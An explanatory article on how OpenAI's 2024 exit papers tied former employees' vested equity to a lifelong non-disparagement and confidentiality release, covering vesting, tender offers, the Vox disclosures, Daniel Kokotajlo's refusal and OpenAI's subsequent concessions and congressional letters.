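# Non-disparagement agreements and equity threats at AI companies

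## What are non-disparagement agreements and equity clawbacks?

A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company. It can cover even true statements and public information. In an equity clawback, a company takes back shares, or share-like units, that an employee has already earned. The two have little to do with each other unless a company links them by letting departing employees keep their earned shares only if they promise not to criticise it.

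That combination drew wide attention in May 2024, when journalists reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had included it in its exit papers. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the papers had contained a provision on "potential equity cancellation" and said that OpenAI had never used it. The dispute involved contract and pay terms that are easy to confuse.

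### Secrecy and criticism

Most people who join a technology company sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise not to reveal the company's non-public information, such as source code, unreleased products or internal test results. Employees can still share opinions and criticism unless the company drafts the agreement broadly, for instance by treating everything they learned at work as confidential.

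If a researcher leaves an AI company and tells an interviewer, "I think the company is reckless," an ordinary confidentiality agreement does not cover the remark, because it reveals no secret. A non-disparagement agreement very probably does, because the remark hurts the company's reputation, even if the researcher is right. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes a similar remark, also without technical detail, that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made in June 2024. He said the company was "recklessly racing" to be the first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning a program that can do anything a human can.

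Defamation law gives companies a remedy against damaging lies even without a non-disparagement agreement. The attorney Christine Shen makes this point about invented stories in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* (2024), a commentary against silencing clauses. A non-disparagement clause therefore mostly adds control over true statements and honest opinions.

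That control matters more in AI than in most industries because the companies hold most of the information about the risks of their own systems. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but generally only employees can see unreleased models, the safety tests the company ran or skipped, and staff arguments over whether a result was good enough. A confidentiality agreement stops employees from publishing the details, often for good reason, since some would help competitors or attackers. A former employee bound only by that agreement can still say in general terms that they lost confidence in the company's safety work, which may prompt a journalist or regulator to ask questions. A non-disparagement agreement prohibits even that general statement.

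### When people sign, and what they get

New hires sign confidentiality agreements along with their employment contracts, in exchange for the job. They may also sign non-disparagement agreements then, but employees more typically sign those when they leave. When an employer and an employee settle a dispute over, say, unpaid wages or discrimination, the company pays, the employee drops the claim, and both may agree to keep quiet. A company that lays someone off may offer severance, which is money on top of the wages it already owes. The severance papers usually include a general release, in which the employee gives up legal claims against the employer, and often a non-disparagement clause as well.

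Shen describes the severance version as a standard trade in which the employee receives money for agreeing never to say anything negative about the company. Some of these clauses are mutual, so the company also promises not to disparage the employee. Shen doubts that the company's promise is worth much in practice, because the people who could prove a breach are mostly current staff, who may have confidentiality duties of their own and do not want the evidence traced back to them.

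A company may ask even an employee who resigns, with no dispute and no severance, to sign papers when they leave. It is then much less obvious what the employee gets in return.

Suppose an employee leaves with vested equity (shares already earned) worth $2 million, and the company offers $50,000 in severance in exchange for a non-disparagement promise. An employee who refuses gives up the $50,000 but keeps the $2 million. Now suppose the company offers no new money and instead says the shares are at risk unless the employee signs. Signing then brings the employee nothing new, and refusing could cost $2 million, 40 times as much as in the first case.

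Such a demand is an equity threat, meaning a statement or contract term that says the holder may lose vested equity, or the ability to sell it, by refusing to sign or stay silent. It can work even if the company never carries it out, because the employee has to decide without knowing whether the company will. The California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes called threats to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual" in an interview with the news site Vox, quoted by Business Insider. A company might answer that its equity documents always contained the condition, so the employee never owned the shares outright. Leaving aside whether a court would accept it, that answer seems fairly strong if the employee saw and understood the condition before taking the job, and weak if the condition appeared only in the exit papers.

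### Vesting and the cliff

Equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay. Employees accept a lower starting salary for the chance of a large gain if the company does well. Stock-based pay at OpenAI averages $1.5 million per employee across a staff of about 4,000, the highest average for any technology startup in history, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). A $2 million holding is therefore not unusual for someone who has worked there for a couple of years.

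Employees earn an equity grant over time by staying at the company, a process called vesting. On a common schedule, a $2 million grant vests over four years at $500,000 a year, if the share price stays flat. Many companies add a vesting cliff, a minimum period before anything vests. With a one-year cliff, a person who quits after eleven months leaves with none of the grant, while a person who quits after twelve leaves with a quarter of it. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes the cliff as a method startups have used for decades to keep staff from leaving.

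Someone who leaves this imaginary job after two years has $1 million vested and gives up the other $1 million. An equity threat concerns the vested half. Giving up the unvested half is normal, and hardly anyone would call it a clawback.

OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from the usual twelve months to six in April 2025, and in December it told employees that it would end the cliff altogether (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, citing a Wall Street Journal report). The stated purpose was to let new hires take risks without fearing dismissal before their first equity vested. A side effect is that someone who leaves OpenAI after only a few months can now have vested equity to lose.

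### Tender offers

Vested equity in a private company is hard to turn into cash. Shareholders in a listed company can sell their shares on an exchange within seconds. A private company has no such market, its agreements with shareholders typically let it block transfers, and securities law limits resale. Some employees still find private buyers, but the main route to cash before a stock market listing is a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges, usually at one fixed price, with a deadline and a limit on how much each person may sell.

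OpenAI's December 2024 sale illustrates how much the organiser decides. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*, set out the terms. The Japanese investor SoftBank would buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share. Roughly 400 current and former employees who had received their units more than two years before could each sell up to $10 million, and had until 24 December to choose. Because $2 billion of stock was eligible, as much as $400 million could go unsold. Under OpenAI's rules, former employees would bear that shortfall, as they were assured of selling only $2 million each, while current employees could sell the full $10 million.

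These rules were looser than those of earlier tender offers, which had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who went to competitors, according to Goldman. After criticism, OpenAI told staff in June 2024 that current and former employees would participate equally. The priority given to current employees six months later is hard to reconcile with that statement.

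The sums have since grown. The Information reported an early tender offer that valued OpenAI at roughly $27 billion. By October 2025 the valuation was $500 billion, and current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*. More than 600 people sold in that round, and around 75 of them reached a new cap of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. In August 2026 the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* that OpenAI itself had bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, without bringing in outside investors.

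### Profit participation units

In 2024, OpenAI's employees held profit participation units (PPUs) rather than ordinary stock, though news reports on the earlier sales call them "shares". A PPU was a claim on future profits that employees owned through a separate company. Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn’t selling equity* explains that OpenAI offered PPUs in place of the stock options and restricted stock units that other technology companies use. This followed from OpenAI's structure at the time, in which a nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary and investors also bought a share of the subsidiary's profits. A PPU was worth what buyers at a tender offer would pay for a claim on profits that OpenAI might never make.

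PPUs appear to be gone. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced that its profit-making arm had become a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. All equity holders now own "the same type of traditional stock", according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When the change took effect, the nonprofit held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The page does not use the term PPU, but its wording leaves no room for a separate class of profit units. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also lists employees among the holders of regular equity and adds that the old profit caps are gone. The equity remained hard to sell because OpenAI stayed private.

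### Cancellation, forced repurchase and exclusion from sales

People use "clawback" loosely for several things a company might do to a holder of vested equity, and their effects differ considerably. For example, a former employee might hold about 9,500 vested shares, worth $2 million at the December 2024 price of $210 a share.

**Cancellation** wipes the holding out. The company declares the equity void, and the $2 million becomes zero.

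**Forced repurchase** means that the company buys the shares back whether or not the holder wants to sell, at a price the company sets. At $210 a share, the holder receives the full $2 million in cash and may not mind much. At half that price, the holder receives $1 million. At $1 a share, the payment is about $9,500, which is little better than having the shares cancelled. Even at a fair price, the holder loses any later growth. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in December 2024 to $852 billion in August 2026, and a holding that kept pace would have grown from $2 million to nearly $11 million. The real figure would be lower, because a company that raises money issues new shares, and each old share then represents a smaller part of the company. If the valuation had fallen instead, a forced sale at $210 would have spared the holder a loss.

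**Exclusion from sales** means that the company does not let the holder into the tender offer. The holder keeps all 9,500 shares, still shown as worth $2 million on their statement. In December 2024 a former employee who qualified could count on selling at least $2 million, in this example the entire holding, while an excluded one would have sold nothing. The exclusion may only delay the sale if the company later lists its shares, but the holder may lose the whole $2 million if the company fails first. In the meantime the holder cannot spend the money or spread the risk, and may face a tax bill on equity that they cannot sell. A company that does this can still truthfully say that it has never taken back anyone's vested equity.

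A company can exclude holders from share sales only while it stays private. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, priced its first public share offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, with trading due to begin on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Some employees may have to wait to sell, because the company's filing sets earliest resale dates for restricted shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). After those dates, holders no longer need the company's invitation to sell, but a listing doesn't prevent the company from cancelling equity or forcing its repurchase where a contract allows it.

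Anthropic's employee share sale earlier in 2026 came in below the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly been ready to spend, and 金融界 suggests that some employees expected to do better by waiting for the company's listing. OpenAI's employees will have to wait longer. In August, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told them that the company would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By 1 December, the expected date was the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Until then, OpenAI's tender offers remain the main way for its current and former staff to turn their shares into cash.

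## What did OpenAI's exit papers say?

People who resigned from OpenAI in early 2024 received a separation letter and a contract headed "General Release". In the letter, the company told them to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Those who signed the contract promised never to disparage OpenAI or reveal the contract's terms.

The journalist Kelsey Piper described the contract in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), published by the news site Vox on 17 May. Five days later, Vox ran Piper's second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and published the most important of them. Readers could then trace the mechanism through the papers that governed employees' equity and the messages OpenAI sent when a departing employee hesitated.

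### A condition in the equity papers

OpenAI's employees held their profit participation units indirectly, through two companies. They owned units in Aestas Management Company, LLC, which owned matching units in Aestas, LLC. OpenAI GP, LLC, whose chief executive was Sam Altman, managed Aestas, LLC.

In the separation letter, OpenAI (2024) cited section 4 of the agreement that came with each grant of units as the basis for the 60-day rule. The company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), dated 10 April 2023, contained the same rule in more detail. Section 7.5(c) gave a departing holder 60 days to deliver a general release of claims. If the holder missed the deadline, their units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero" from the day they left, and they would have to return any profits the company had paid them since. If a holder died, their estate had to sign the release. A separate clause already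 cancelled unvested units, so the 60-day rule affected only vested units.

Piper wrote on Twitter at the time that nobody she had spoken to at OpenAI had given the 60-day rule much thought, and that even a careful reader might have expected to sign only a waiver of claims. Section 7.5(c) described the release as covering claims about the company up to the day of departure, but it also required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". The agreement put only three limits on that power. The company could not use the release to take away a holder's right to indemnification, their claim to payouts it had withheld through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or their rights over anything that happened after they left.

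How much employees had agreed to depends on what "acceptable" means. If it let OpenAI put any terms it liked in the release, employees had promised to sign a document they had never seen, and they kept their vested equity only if they accepted its terms. If it only let OpenAI check the drafting of an ordinary waiver, a departing employee who offered such a waiver had met the condition, and OpenAI had no right to ask for more. The narrower reading seems more natural, since the clause is about legal claims and never mentions criticism, but OpenAI acted on the broader one.

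### What the release contained

OpenAI offered no severance or anything else new in return for the signature. The only benefit listed in paragraph 1 of the release is that the employee keeps the units that had already vested.

Two later paragraphs made keeping that equity conditional on complying with the agreement. In paragraph 2, the employee accepted that they had no right to any OpenAI equity except through this contract, and that "payment" in it could mean equity. Paragraph 11 then entitled OpenAI, if it established a breach, to recover "any payments made to Employee under this Agreement", including equity, plus its legal fees. Under this wording, someone with $2 million in vested units who signed in 2024 and gave a scathing interview in 2034 could still face a demand for the whole holding.

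The ban on criticism was in paragraph 14, where the employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party. The ban also protected the company's officers, directors, staff, equity holders, affiliates and lawyers. It had no exception for true statements. It also had no end date, which is why Piper wrote that it bound people for the rest of their lives. It was narrowed a little by the requirement that the statement be "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A former employee could perhaps have argued that a measured technical criticism had no such aim, but they would have risked losing their equity if the argument failed.

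In this version, OpenAI did not promise in return not to disparage the employee. Some departing employees must have negotiated such a promise, because when the company dropped its non-disparagement clauses later that month, it made an exception for agreements where the promise was mutual.

The release made some exceptions. Under paragraph 5, the employee could file charges with a state or federal agency, give it information and take part in its investigations. Paragraph 14 preserved the right to "protected concerted activity" under US labour law, which roughly means employees acting together over their working conditions. The employee could also obey a court order, but had to promptly notify OpenAI's human resources department. None of these exceptions covered an interview with a journalist, a blog post or a conversation with an outside researcher about whether OpenAI was behaving responsibly.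 An employee who went to an agency also gave up any money that might result, including any the agency recovered on their behalf.

Other clauses blocked ways around the ban. Paragraph 12 restated the duty of confidentiality and defined the protected information broadly, to include trade secrets, computer programs, and "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies". Former employees needed written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose any of it. A former safety researcher who wrote in neutral language that the company had moved people off safety work might comply with paragraph 14 but still breach paragraph 12, because it covered "staffing", if the information was not already public.

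Paragraphs 6 and 7 contained the waiver of claims that gave the document its name. Employees waived claims over discrimination, retaliation, unpaid bonuses, defamation and whistleblowing, as far as the law allowed, including claims they did not yet know they had, while OpenAI released no claims of its own.

Disputes would go to an arbitrator in San Francisco instead of a judge or jury. The two sides would split the arbitration costs, and the loser would normally pay the winner's lawyers. The employee confirmed in paragraph 9 that they were signing voluntarily and without duress, and in paragraph 16 that they had not relied on any statement outside the written agreement. If a manager had privately assured someone that OpenAI would never interfere with their equity, paragraph 16 would have made that assurance hard to use later.

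### Silence about the agreement itself

In paragraph 10 the employee promised to keep the terms of the release confidential "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, which the release limited to a spouse or domestic partner, parents and children. The employee was liable if any of those people passed the terms on. The clause made exceptions for disclosures required by law, rights under labour law and information about sexual harassment or abuse.

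Piper reported that a former employee would break the agreement merely by acknowledging that it existed. The text Vox published is slightly narrower, since it keeps the "terms and monetary settlement amount" confidential. Under that wording, a former employee could arguably have admitted to signing exit papers, but could hardly have explained that the papers stopped them from criticising OpenAI, because that was one of the terms.

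Outsiders therefore had no way to interpret a former employee's silence. When Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on control of future superhuman systems, left in May 2024, his only public statement at first was "I resigned." Readers could not know whether he had nothing to add, was taking his time, or risked losing his equity if he said more. People speculated for days before he explained that he thought OpenAI had moved away from a culture of safety. Piper's reports do not establish whether Leike had signed anything.

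### Seven days to decide

The separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but under paragraph 24 the release it offered became "null and void" if they did not sign within seven days. An employee who missed the seven-day deadline had not yet lost any units under the Aestas agreement, but needed a new release acceptable to OpenAI to meet the 60-day condition.

Vox reviewed two cases in which the papers expired after seven days. In one, an employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied in a spring 2024 email that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". In the other, an employee asked for two more weeks. OpenAI replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Vox asked four specialists in employment and labour law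 whether this was standard practice, and Benton-Hayes replied that such threats were unusual.

A week is a short time to find a lawyer, explain an unusual equity structure and get advice on a 25-paragraph contract. OpenAI also answered a request for more time by repeating the threat. Its emails said "could impact" and did not announce a cancellation, but someone with most of their savings in OpenAI units had little reason to find that reassuring. According to Vox, most former employees gave in.

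### What happened when someone refused

One former employee, who described OpenAI's methods to Vox as a "legal retaliation toolbox", declined to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. The company then sent him a second set of papers. These dropped the warning that OpenAI could cancel his units, but if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale that OpenAI arranged while it was a private company.

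The change made legal sense for OpenAI. To cancel units, it would have had to defend its view that a "general release" could include a lifelong ban on criticism, but it could restrict share sales without making that argument. Section 7.9 of the Aestas, LLC agreement let the manager decide when a tender offer took place, how many units people could sell, at what price, and which holders could take part. The agreement gave holders no grounds to insist on being included. Section 7.2 also barred them from selling privately without the company's consent.

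Vox asked OpenAI whether it had used this tactic or planned to. A spokesperson answered that former employees had historically been eligible to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect that to change. This answer covers people who join a competitor, but Vox had asked about people who refuse to sign. It is also hard to reconcile with Goldman's account that the early tender offers penalised former staff who had gone to rivals, unless the penalty was something other than a lower price. Vox could not find out who had authorised the second threat.

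### What OpenAI could do to people who had signed

Former employees told Vox that they were still nervous after OpenAI's first public reassurances, because the company could drop one threat and keep others. The Aestas agreement largely supports their concern.

In the separation letter, OpenAI declared the departing employee a "Withdrawn Member" of the holding company. Under sections 7.4 and 7.8, a withdrawn member kept the economic value of their units but lost any vote and any right to see the company's books. Once a year they could pay an independent accounting firm to check whether they had received all the distributions due to them, but the firm could only answer yes or no.

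Section 7.8(g) allowed the company to buy out a withdrawn member "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion", for cash equal to the fair market value of the units. A former employee who had signed and kept every promise could still be forced to sell their stake and miss any later growth in its value.

Section 7.5(d) went further and let the company cancel outright the vested units of a holder it had removed on certain grounds. These included "Cause" and a good-faith finding that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse to the interests of the Company or its Affiliates". Other grounds concerned improper admission to the company and stakes split among too many owners. Vox summarised this as a power to wipe out the equity of any employee whom the company terminates, which is broader than the clause, since losing one's job was not among the grounds.

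Section 7.5(d) dealt with people whom OpenAI removed as members, and a former employee had stopped being a member on the day they left. A company might well argue that public accusations of recklessness are materially adverse to its interests, but the clause looks more useful against a critic still inside the company than against one who resigned, signed the release and spoke up a year later. For that former employee, the danger came from the release, forced repurchase and the tender offers.

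### Who signed the papers

Altman signed the Aestas agreement three times, once for the manager, OpenAI GP, LLC, and twice on behalf of the members, for whom OpenAI GP held a power of attorney. He thus formally agreed to the cancellation clauses for both the company that would use them and the holders who stood to lose by them. Such powers of attorney save a company with many holders from having to collect every signature, but they also mean that Altman's signature is not evidence that the holders had read the clauses.

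Diane Yoon, OpenAI's vice president of people, signed the separation letter. Jason Kwon countersigned it for OpenAI GP as general counsel. The release has a signature block for Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and Vox reported that he signed it.

Altman said in his apology of 18 May that he had not known about the provision. His signature shows that he had formally approved the terms 13 months earlier. Gizmodo took the signatures as a sign that he did know, but his is weaker evidence than that, because the 60-day rule is on page 51 of a dense legal agreement and chief executives sign many lawyer-drafted documents without reading them to the end.

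It is much harder to believe that the people who signed the separation letter didn't know what it required. The letter is short, and the condition appears on its first page in plain English: "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days". Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier, and that he was responsible for the delay. OpenAI's lawyers may have long treated the sentence as routine and not considered its effect when combined with the release. The emails to employees who asked for more time make that explanation less plausible, because whoever wrote them understood the connection well enough to use it.

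### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and had left by 18 April 2024. He wrote publicly that he had quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He did not sign the exit agreement.

Kokotajlo's equity was worth about $2 million, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024). In an online discussion that spring, he wrote that it was unclear how to value the units, but that they would probably have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. When asked, he confirmed that this total included the equity, so the family had $15 left for every $85 he was giving up. If TIME's figure and his percentage reflect the same valuation, everything else the family owned was worth about $350,000.

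He explained in the same discussion that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company in future, though he did not yet know what he would want to say, and that media attention scared him a bit. He also wrote that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Another participant then asked whether he could have done more good by keeping the money and giving it away. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so by refusing he avoided only the additional promises that came with leaving.

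Kokotajlo believed he would lose his equity by refusing to sign. Piper reported on 17 May that he had confirmed he had to surrender it to leave without signing, and Kokotajlo himself wrote of the equity he "gave up". This matched what OpenAI told departing employees in its standard letter. Vox did not name the employees whose emails it quoted, so there is no good basis for attributing any of those emails to him.

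By the end of May, after OpenAI had dropped the condition, Kokotajlo confirmed that he still had his vested units. He had expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he made his decision. His case is a poor test of what OpenAI would otherwise have done, because the company never had to choose whether to carry out the threat. If his last day was close to 18 April, his 60 days ran until about the middle of June, and OpenAI dropped the condition more than three weeks before that.

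### How many people signed, and did anyone lose equity?

Nobody has published a reliable count of the people who signed. The release and letter that Vox printed have the employee's name blacked out, and they don't show how many others signed the same form. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from the weeks after the reports, refers to "hundreds" of former employees who could not criticise the company. That is plausible if the provision dates from 2019 and most departing employees signed, but it is an outsider's estimate. Not every former employee was bound. Cullen O'Keefe, who left OpenAI to become director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, said in May 2024 that he had no non-disparagement obligations to the company, but he did not say how he had avoided them.

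The documents contain no case in which OpenAI cancelled someone's vested units, and no former employee in either of Piper's reports describes one. OpenAI has repeatedly denied doing so. In a message to former staff on 23 May, it wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the recipient had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). People close to the company had told Piper that they understood an earlier, similar statement to be a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

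Both accounts can be true. A company can tell every departing employee that their equity depends on signing, leading its own staff to believe this is the policy, and still never cancel a unit. If nearly everyone signs, the company rarely has to decide whether to cancel anyone's equity. The denial also covers only cancellation, not exclusion from tender offers. The published papers show that OpenAI threatened to exclude former employees who refused to sign, but they document no case in which it did so.

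## How did the terms come out, and what did OpenAI withdraw?

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. The next day Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist, announced that he was leaving, and Jan Leike, who led the company's long-term safety team with him, resigned within hours. Sutskever's departure was not very surprising, because he had helped to oust Altman as chief executive in November 2023 before backing his return. Leike explained his resignation on 17 May, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

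Piper's first report came out the same day. OpenAI had not answered her questions by publication, but a spokesperson told her afterwards that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so because someone hadn't signed a release.

Altman apologised on Saturday 18 May. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that the cancellation provision should never have been in any document, and that "this is on me". He added that staff had been fixing the exit papers for about a month, and that any worried former employee who had signed the old ones could contact him. Under that offer, former employees remained bound by their promises not to criticise OpenAI unless they personally asked its chief executive to release them.

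On Wednesday 22 May, Vox published the leaked documents, with the executives' signatures on them. OpenAI sent a fuller statement that day, which Vox added to the story at 7:32 p.m. Eastern. In it, the company said for the first time that it would drop the non-disparagement clause and release people who had already signed it. The memo to former staff followed on 23 May, six days after the first report.

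### The memo of 23 May

OpenAI addressed the memo to each former employee and showed it to current staff. In it, OpenAI first conceded that it "may have" told the recipient to sign a release with a non-disparagement clause in order to keep their units. It then said that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the recipient had signed. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement clause or any non-solicitation terms, which restrict a former employee from recruiting old colleagues. In its public statement, OpenAI added that it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

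In the memo, OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel the equity of people who had refused to sign, and it released those who had signed from both the ban on criticism and the penalty for breaking it. These concessions went well beyond Altman's apology, which had dealt only with equity.

The memo was a promise by OpenAI alone, not an amended contract signed by both sides. A former employee who relied on it to criticise OpenAI would have had a good defence if the company sued, but a cautious lawyer would have preferred a signed release. It is also uncertain whether everyone received the same assurance. A few former employees publicly confirmed that they had received the email, and Bloomberg reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past staff. Anyone not released might still have had to keep the terms of their agreement secret, so the lack of public complaints doesn't tell us much.

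### What the memo left in place

OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements, which has some logic because each side had given something. But OpenAI could have waived its own right to enforce these agreements and still kept its promise not to disparage the former employees. The people most likely to have mutual agreements were those with the bargaining power to negotiate them, presumably including senior staff who knew a good deal about how the company was run.

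The announced changes left the release's broad duty of confidentiality in place, so former employees could now criticize the company but still had to be careful about explaining their reasons. People who had signed also remained bound by their waiver of legal claims.

The largest gap concerned the sale of equity. In late May a former employee wrote to ask the company whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers, and whether it would ever force former staff to sell their units back. He had received no reply when CNBC published *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) on 11 June. OpenAI told CNBC that it was responding to individual inquiries.

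According to the same report, former staff typically sold months after current employees in OpenAI's three tender offers up to March 2024. In at least two of the rounds, former staff could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Under those limits, a current employee with $10 million in vested units could sell everything in one round, but a former employee with the same amount would need five rounds, or about five years at the one round a year that OpenAI was aiming for. OpenAI excluded people who had joined a competitor from the official offer, and they had to sell in separate deals with OpenAI or with investors it had approved. OpenAI said that all sellers in a tender offer must by law receive certain information, which in earlier rounds had included unannounced terms of its dealings with Microsoft. That is a reasonable ground for handling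 competitors' staff separately, but it doesn't explain the lower limit for a former employee who had gone to a university.

OpenAI also said that former staff had always been eligible to sell "at the same price". This was consistent with these arrangements, under which the price was the same but the timing and the amount differed. In June a spokesperson told CNBC that all "eligible" people had been able to sell, regardless of what they had signed on leaving. This came closer to answering Vox's earlier question about people who refused to sign, but the company decided who was eligible. Its exit papers required sellers to comply with all applicable company policies, "as determined by OpenAI".

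Some former employees feared something worse than a delay and asked whether OpenAI could take their units for nothing. The company had the power to buy them out at fair market value, and with each grant they had sent the tax authorities a form that listed its fair market value as $0. Their fear was understandable but probably misplaced. A claim on future profits can be worth nothing for tax purposes on the day of the grant and millions of dollars a few years later, and a buyout would presumably have used the later value. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0.

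### The June policy on share sales

About a week after CNBC's report, OpenAI circulated new written rules through the software it used to administer equity. Current and former staff would have the same sales limit. People who worked for competitors could join the official tender offers on the same terms as other former employees. The company also said it would not enforce any provision that forced holders to sell at fair market value and would revise its equity documents to match, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

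The new policy's one stated exception gave current staff priority if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. The priority for current employees in the December 2024 sale followed this written policy. That sale also suggests that the change for competitors' staff took effect. Goldman noted that three of Anthropic's leaders, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI in 2021, seemingly qualified to sell any OpenAI shares they still held. Anthropic would not comment on whether any of its employees were taking part.

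OpenAI gave up forced repurchase in a written policy, along with most of the differences in how it treated current and former staff in tender offers. The policy was less clear about donation rounds, in which the company had let current employees give vested equity to charity and claim the tax benefit. CNBC also reported no change to the rule that sellers must comply with company policies. A policy is also easier to reverse than a contract. Altman went further on 1 August, saying that in May the company had voided the provisions that gave it the right to cancel vested equity. OpenAI does not appear to have published the amended text, so outsiders cannot check whether this covered every ground for cancellation in the Aestas agreement or only the failure to sign a release. The conversion of employees' units into ordinary stock in October 2025 has probably made the old wording obsolete, leaving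 the agreement that governs the new shares as the relevant one.

### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress tried to obtain the revised documents. By then, current and former AI staff had published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public, and OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the company's agreements.

On 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz and four Senate colleagues sent Altman a letter with twelve questions, two of them about the exit terms (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked whether the company would remove any other provision that could penalise employees who raised concerns in public, such as by excluding them from tender offers.

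Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July, two weeks before the deadline. He answered the first question by pledging not to enforce the agreements except where they were mutual, as NDTV (2024) reported. On tender offers, he wrote only that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so, which did not answer the senators' question. The omission is odd, because the June policy would have given him a fairly good answer. Perhaps the company's lawyers did not want to turn an internal policy into a commitment to the Senate, but the letter gave former employees no new reason to feel safe.

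Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator with a long record on whistleblower protection, wrote to OpenAI the next day. His staff had already asked twice for records, on 19 and 29 July, and his spokesperson told The Washington Post (2024) that the company had not yet handed them over. Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI to provide, by 15 August, copies of the updated agreements and the number of employees who had requested its permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the paper that the company had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees" in May. Taken literally, that contradicted Kwon's letter of the day before, which still made an exception for mutual agreements.

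A third letter came on 8 August from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats. Warren and Trahan (2024) asked for the May memo, a follow-up message that OpenAI had sent in July, and the documents it had updated that month. Kwon had pointed to an employee handbook that let staff report to any government agency, and they asked a question the earlier letters had missed, which was whether the handbook or an employee's signed agreement would govern if the two conflicted. Without an answer, a cautious employee would have had to assume that the signed agreement did. Warren and Trahan also asked how many reports had come in through an anonymous hotline that OpenAI had opened in March 2024. Their deadline was 22 August, and no public reply seems to exist.

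### Why OpenAI gave way so quickly

Press coverage drove the timing of OpenAI's concessions. The company made its first statement on equity within hours of the first Vox report, offered to release people from non-disparagement on the day of the second, and retreated on repurchase and tender offers about a week after CNBC described them. Altman said the company was already revising the papers, which may well be true, but that does not explain why each concession came so soon after a news report, or why they came one at a time.

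Companies often wait out bad press, but this story also set off what Vox called a "firestorm" inside OpenAI. Every current employee would eventually leave, and staff tended to regard vested equity as already theirs, like salary they had been paid. In early June, a resigning employee tagged Altman in one of the company's main Slack channels and asked how he expected people to trust him with artificial general intelligence when he had failed at the "much more basic task" of not threatening departing staff. Altman had good reason to take such anger seriously, because an uproar among staff and investors had helped restore him to his job six months earlier.

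Hiring gave the company another reason. Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps technology workers sell private shares, told CNBC that employees eventually become ex-employees, and that a company that treats former employees as opponents sends a signal to its current ones. A recruit who sees a one in ten chance of losing a $2 million grant should value it at about $1.8 million, so a rival could outbid OpenAI with a smaller offer.

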